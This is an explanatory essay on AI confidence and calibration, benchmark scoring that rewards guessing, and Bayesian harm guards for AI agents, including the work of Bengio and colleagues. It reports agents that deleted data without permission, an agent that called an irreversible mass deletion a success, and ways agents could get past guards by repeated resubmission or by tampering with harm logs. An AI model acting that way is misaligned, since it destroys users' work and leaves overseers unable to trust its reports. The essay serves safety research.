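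Confidence stated in words was even less informative in the psychiatric test. The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of replies, including all 23 missed emergencies. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 11 models' stated probabilities gave any warning of severe errors, using emergency-department conversations generated from hospital records. It counted an error as severe if a model chose one of the two least urgent of five levels for a patient whose recorded level was one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough severe errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident in their severe errors, which suggests that their probabilities could help identify cases for a person to review.

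Even a perfectly calibrated confidence rating can mislead if a trigger uses it directly. If a chatbot is 90% sure that a patient can safely wait, there is still a 10% chance that waiting is dangerous, which is five times the 2% threshold in the asthma example. A triage system should therefore prompt the chatbot for the probability of the dangerous outcome rather than its confidence in the advice.

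Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as the probability. For free text, software first has to group answers that mean the same thing. The method works when a model gives varying answers to questions it can't answer correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong.

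The triage errors, by contrast, tended to repeat. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 13 chatbots the same messages three times, and a chatbot's three answers to a message agreed in 91% of cases. The majority answer was right only about 52% of the time, so at most about 57% of the unanimous answers can have been correct. Treating unanimous answers as certain would have been badly overconfident. Part of the agreement came from a setting that kept randomness low, but more randomness would not correct an error that the model makes consistently. An ensemble of weather forecasts has the same weakness when all its members underestimate the wind speed.

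### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, offer an explanation for confident wrong answers, known as hallucinations. Some errors come from the first stage of training, because certain facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

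Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests therefore train them to guess when they do not know the answer.

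Their remedy is to include a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

If we set this to zero and multiply by 1 − t, we get p(1 − t) = (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p = t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score when p is above t and a negative one when p is below t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points.

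| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, 9-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 |

This is the cost-loss rule applied to answering. Withholding an answer gives up the 1 point a correct one would earn, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a correct one. The cost-loss ratio is 1/10, so the model should withhold any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

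Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question and the user. They propose stating the confidence threshold, t, openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, and building it into the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests. Testers could then vary t and check whether the model withholds more answers as the penalty rises.

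A penalty can encourage a model to act on its doubts, but it does not help when the model is confidently wrong, as the chatbots were about the psychiatric emergencies they missed. In medicine, answering "I don't know" can also do harm, because a patient with ketoacidosis who gets no advice may stay at home. A question or a conditional plan would be more useful, but the scoring has no category for either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is incomplete.

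### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm reported the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

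| Model | Reported | Rate of guessing when it lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The differences are large enough to matter when choosing a model for work where a made-up fact could do harm. But the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%, and on one version of the firm's leaderboard the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of answers correct. The rate also doesn't catch lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers.

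Artificial Analysis's main score, the Omniscience Index, combines knowledge and guessing. Correct answers raise the score, wrong ones lower it, and refusals do not affect it. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, which implies that about 24% of its answers were wrong. It guessed wrongly on roughly three quarters of the questions it did not get right, but still had one of the best scores.

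The index weights right and wrong answers equally, which corresponds to t = 0.5, so answering raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. With the 9-point penalty for t = 0.9, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.1 would score 67 − 9 × 24, or −149, while a model that declined everything would score 0. The best model for a quiz may therefore be a poor choice for giving drug doses. This calculation does not predict how Claude Fable 5.1 would behave in a clinic, because it might have declined more often if the instructions had set that penalty.

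Hallucination rates from different sources can also measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Those figures are comparable with Artificial Analysis's rates only if they have the same denominator. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest gives wrong answers to 3% of all questions.

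A low rate of guessing on factual questions may not carry over to triage, where the model often has the relevant facts. ChatGPT Health had the basic facts about ketoacidosis, but its errors were about how urgently to act.

### What people do with an AI's stated confidence

People are poor at detecting when an AI is wrong. Shekar and colleagues, in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice Despite Low Accuracy* (2025), showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and from a language model. The participants could not reliably tell the two apart and rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

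*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's trust in a model's answers with the model's own token probabilities. People overestimated how often the standard answers were right, and longer explanations raised their trust without being more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe. This suggests that a model can have useful information about its own uncertainty that its usual wording doesn't convey.

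An expression of doubt can also reduce over-reliance. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

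Showing people numerical confidence has had mixed results. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage led people to rely on it more when the percentage was high and less when it was low. Their decisions were no more accurate, probably because they had little information that the AI lacked. Showing volunteers the odds of ice improved their decisions in the road-salting experiments, but those volunteers also knew what each mistake would cost. A patient who reads "70% confident" may not know how much harm a mistake could do, or even what the percentage refers to.

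*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that badly calibrated confidence led users to make worse decisions and that they seldom noticed the problem. When told about it, they trusted the AI less, but they then ignored much of its good advice, and their decisions did not improve. A developer who knows that a chatbot is overconfident should therefore correct the stated confidence before showing it, rather than add a warning and leave patients to adjust for it.

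## A proposal to block an AI agent's actions when the probability of harm is too high

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for instance by running commands, sending emails or moving money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists incidents in which agents destroyed data without permission. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, entered the wrong location for a folder and ran a command to delete its user's home directory. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it, whereas bad medical advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone follows it.

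*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that blocks an agent's suggested action if a separate model's estimate of the probability of harm is above a limit. This is the cost-loss rule again, with the lost benefit of the action as the cost of protection. The proposal adds a way to handle several explanations of a situation that fit the evidence but imply different levels of danger.

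### Three explanations for one folder

Suppose an agent suggests deleting a folder to free up disk space. The guard has three possible explanations of what the folder contains and starts with a prior probability for each. It then finds that nobody has changed the folder for a month. To update, it multiplies each prior by the probability of this observation if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by their total, 0.60, to get posterior probabilities that add up to 1.

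| The folder contains | Prior | Chance of a month without changes | Product | Posterior | Chance that deleting it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Old files with a backup | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Data for a program still in use | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is

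0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.033,

and the least likely explanation contributes nine tenths of it. Whether the guard blocks the deletion depends on which estimate it uses.

| The guard uses | Estimated chance of harm | It blocks if the limit is below |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely explanation | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The average | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| The worst of the three | 60% | 60% |

With a limit of 1%, the first guard allows the deletion and the other two block it. With a limit of 10%, only the worst-case guard blocks it.

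If the posteriors are right, using the average minimises expected loss. But the true risk can be higher than the average. If a program is using the folder, the chance of harm is 60%, about 18 times the average. Bengio and colleagues compare the explanations to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory. If the others outvote that expert, the committee will misjudge the danger. To be sure that the true risk is below the limit, the guard has to use the explanation that gives the highest probability of harm. Like any worst-case rule, it also has to discount implausible explanations.

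The paper offers two ways to do this. One multiplies each explanation's posterior by its chance of harm, picks the explanation with the largest product, and uses that explanation's chance of harm. In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.03, so the guard uses the third explanation's 60%. If the third posterior had been 0.004, its product would have been 0.0024, and the guard would have used the second explanation's 1% instead.

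The other method goes through the explanations from most to least likely, keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total, and uses the highest chance of harm among those it keeps. The third explanation has a posterior of 0.05 and brings the running total to 1, so it counts only if α is 0.05 or less. If α is 0.1, the guard keeps only the first two and estimates the risk at 1%, which is lower than the average. To protect against this, a designer could calculate both the average and this estimate, and block the action if either is too high.

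### What the bounds promise

The simpler of the paper's two main bounds applies to independent observations, like repeated rolls of one die. It assumes that the true explanation is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two explanations make identical predictions. With enough data, the true explanation then becomes the most likely one and remains so. After that, the product method never underestimates the risk. The explanation it picks has a product at least as large as the true explanation's and a posterior no larger, so its probability of harm must be at least as high. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, and the guard has no way to detect when it has enough.

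An agent's observations are not independent, because they depend on its past actions. The bound for this case relies on a weaker fact, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true explanation never falls below δ times its prior. The true explanation can lose support only through observations that it makes unlikely, so large losses are rare. Formally, 1 divided by its posterior does not rise on average, so it has, for example, at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

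Therefore, if α is less than δ times the truth's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the second method never underestimates the risk of any action, however long the agent runs. If the truth had a prior of 0.20 and the designer wanted 95% assurance, α would have to be below 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.01. The guard would then keep all three explanations of the folder and estimate the risk at 60%. A looser version of the bound skips the selection and divides the largest product by δ times the prior. Here that gives 0.03/0.01, or 300%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

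The guarantee requires a smaller α as the list of explanations grows. If a million explanations start out equally likely, α must be below one in 20 million, so almost any explanation that the data have not ruled out can block an action. A designer who adds explanations to make sure the list includes the true one therefore also makes the guard more cautious.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a known pattern of ten zeros and ones, and its average payout depends on how many of its ones match those in a hidden pattern. The agent learns about the hidden pattern from the payouts and favors the levers that seem to pay best. If a payout exceeds a set level, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers the agent favors are also the dangerous ones. The game also ends after 25 turns or if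 the guard rejects every lever.

The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guard and several limits. One guard was given the true pattern, which was hidden from the others. Another used the average over all patterns. It prevented explosions when the limit was low but often failed to when the limit was higher. The guard based on α rarely rejected a lever when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it rejected almost every lever, which kept the agent safe but earned it little. At values in between, it performed much like the guard that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The product method was about as cautious as a guard with a low α, although the game violated the method's assumption of independent data.

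These results do not show that a cautious guard does better than one that uses the average. They also come from favorable conditions, because the hidden pattern was always one of 1,024 possibilities and the guard could calculate the posterior probability of each one exactly. Even so, 95% assurance would have required an α below 0.00005, close to the end of the range where the guard rejects nearly everything. With a large α, the guard still overestimated the risk in most cases, but these were mainly cases with safer levers. It usually underestimated the risk for levers with a 50% chance of an explosion.

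### Small risks over many actions

Even the cheating guard had many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action over 25 independent actions, and about one in a million over 10,000.

The total also depends on whether the actions share a cause of harm. Suppose an agent deletes 25 folders, each with the average risk of 3.3% from the example. If each folder has its own explanation, the chance of at least one harmful deletion is about 57%. If one explanation covers all 25, the chance is about 12%, but in the worst case the agent destroys about 15 folders of live data. The expected number of harmful deletions is 0.83 in both cases. A limit on single actions applies equally in both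 cases, though in the second a person could notice the first loss and stop the agent.

One remedy would be to give the agent a risk budget and subtract the estimated risk of each action. The chance of any harm cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks, so this works even when the risks are related. It would also let a user use most of the budget on one valuable but risky step. But the budget is only as reliable as the estimates, and an agent that works for months would use up a small budget on routine actions.

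### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already built this kind of caution into the agent itself. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold, β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If the three explanations of the folder were its models, an agent with a β of 90% would keep only the first two and ignore the danger in the third, while an agent with a β of 99% would plan for the third as well.

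The agent's safety comes from its pessimism, which also tends to make it avoid anything new, so it has a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one plausible model of the world and one plausible model of how the mentor behaves, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. If that exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent therefore defers when the mentor might do better, without needing to recognise that an action is dangerous.

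Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the rate of its requests for help approaches zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never cause one that has not happened before. Unlike the guard, which needs a definition of harm, this approach does not require designers to list the disasters they fear. But the mentor may still cause a disaster, and the proof requires the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculations are intractable in general.

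Unlike a pessimistic planner, a guard can be added to an existing agent. But a guard that only blocks actions does not show the agent a safe alternative. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might help limit overcaution.

### Scientist AI

If the model that estimates harm has goals of its own, it could understate the danger of actions that serve them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

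*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety argument. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the model should learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Training rewards the model for matching the posterior, and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction.

The paper then argues that a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which few predictors would do by chance and which training does not directly encourage. Its theorem states that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the share of predictors that are dangerous before training starts, measured at the level of training error where that share is largest. The second is the most that training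 could multiply that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. But these figures are invented, and the argument that the real ones are small is informal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

Unlike the 2024 version, the 2026 guard uses the predictor's overall probability, which averages over explanations, with a limit set low enough to allow for errors. It also now measures how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, ln[p/(1 − p)], compared with withholding it. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, while one that raises it from 30% to 40% increases them by 0.44. A limit of 0.5 would therefore block the first answer and allow the second, although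 the second adds ten times as much risk. A designer who follows the cost-loss rule would want to block the second and allow the first.

Bengio and colleagues set one limit on risk for each answer and another for the whole deployment, which addresses the way small risks add up. But the guard enforces only the per-answer limit. The designer still has to set that limit low enough to keep the total risk within the deployment limit, even if the predictor perfectly matches the posterior. The comparison with withholding an answer also assumes that silence is the safe option, which is not true of a sepsis alarm. And the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

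### What if the truth is not on the list?

All the 2024 bounds fail if the true explanation has a prior of zero. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the model includes only two explanations, that the coin is biased toward heads or that it is equally biased toward tails. The posterior swings between the two forever, at times putting almost all the probability on one or the other. If an action were safe under one of those explanations, the guard would sometimes compute a probability of harm near zero.

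Bengio and colleagues reply that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the explanations closest to the truth. "Closest" here means best at predicting the observations. An explanation can predict thousands of ordinary days correctly and still be wrong about a rare disaster, as TEAM was about the Tohoku earthquake. The reply is therefore weakest for the events that a guard most needs to prevent.

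Exact posteriors are also impractical to compute for anything as complicated as an office computer system, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The 2026 paper argues that errors in such estimates call for wider safety margins but do not give the predictor a motive to deceive. That addresses the worry about hidden goals, but not about agents exploiting the predictor's ordinary errors, which the 2024 paper lists as an open problem. Suppose a guard wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions and sends each rejected one back for revision. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting the number of revisions would help, as would passing the case to a person after a few rejections.

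Someone must also define harm. Both papers would allow a description in ordinary language and treat its possible meanings as part of the uncertainty, so a plausible reading under which an action is harmful would count against that action. Bengio and colleagues concede that producing a definition an agent could not get around might amount to solving the alignment problem. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it determines only what the guard blocks, and the predictor never pursues it as a goal.

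An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. As long as the log works, "harm occurred" and "the log shows harm" predict the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The average would split its weight between the two. A guard with a low enough α would probably keep both, and if tampering counts as harm under one of them, the guard could block the first attempt to tamper.

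### Guards on current agents

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler guard in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. A language model predicts the consequences of each action, and the guard returns risky actions for revision. Because the guard relies on one prediction instead of weighing several explanations, the study tests the general idea but not the Bayesian bounds. The table shows the results on office-style computer tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

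| Agent | Safety, no guard | Safety, with guard | Task completion, no guard | Task completion, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four agents, and two of them completed only slightly fewer tasks. The guard also made the models process about six times as much text. On simulated household tasks, the share that Gemini completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33%, but GLM's share fell from 28% to 21%. When the agent could consult the predictions but was free to ignore them, safety on the office tasks fell for two of the four agents.

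The predictions became less accurate further into the future, which is a serious weakness when the harm comes several steps after the action that causes it. Some of the safety gain remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

### Can agents tell when they will fail?

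A simpler approach would be to let agents estimate their own chances of success and stop when these are low. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models could do about half the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

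*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps on 100 harder programming tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model, it put the chance of success at 77% on average, but only 22% of the attempts had succeeded. If each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, its estimates would imply an average gain of 54 cents a task, but the actual result would be an average loss of 56 cents. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were overconfident too. Their confidence usually fell partway through a task, but by about as much on attempts that later succeeded as on those that failed.

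Telling reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the share of failed attempts they rated at least 70% likely to be correct, from 72% to 45%. For GPT, though, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a statistical correction to the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correcting before anyone treats it as a probability.

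Training can also make an agent's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the result of each attempt. In a text-based household game, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 with no loss of task success. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence could indicate which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less reliable at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to start a task than for deciding when to stop.

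Even a well-calibrated estimate of how likely an agent is to succeed cannot replace an estimate of harm, because the agent can succeed in deleting a folder that the user needed. The same limit applies to a chatbot's confidence in its medical advice.

### Asking before an irreversible step

When the guard's explanations differ as sharply as they do about the folder, it is often sensible to ask the user. Pochampally (2026) tested whether ten models do this in *DelegationBench*, with situations such as a request to clean up a downloads folder. When the models judged a proposed action, they chose to go ahead 17 to 63 percentage points less often if the action was made irreversible. But all ten asked less often when they had to carry out the task themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it performed. The two settings differed in several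 ways, so the cause is unclear.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes simulated tasks in which an agent acted without asking. In one, Gemini 3 Flash carried out an irreversible mass deletion and reported it as a success. In another, only a lack of funds stopped a $5 million transfer.

Prompting an agent just before it acts helps if the relevant facts are on the current page. *SEAM* (2026) paused agents that were about to submit a web form and asked them whether to submit or stop. This reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate work by less than 3 points. The reduction in harmful submissions was 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page, but the question made almost no difference when the agent had read the warning sign in an email several steps earlier.

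Clear rules work better than a model's own judgment. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies on when to ask, and they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. But a rule can drop out of an agent's context. A safety director at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to wait for approval, and it deleted her emails anyway. She believed the instruction had disappeared when the agent summarised its conversation history. Software outside the agent can enforce the rule by refusing to run a deletion until the user approves it. This works less well for general-purpose commands, because a user who approves one may not realise which files it will delete.

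A rule that requires approval for every irreversible step needs no probabilities, and it suits an agent that rarely takes such steps. If the agent asks 100 times a day, the user may start approving requests without reading them, as nurses can come to ignore alarms. The probability of harm could then determine which requests reach the user. If a harmful deletion is 1,000 times as bad as interrupting the user with a question, and the user reliably knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1%. The chance of harm from deleting the folder is 3.3%, so the agent should ask.
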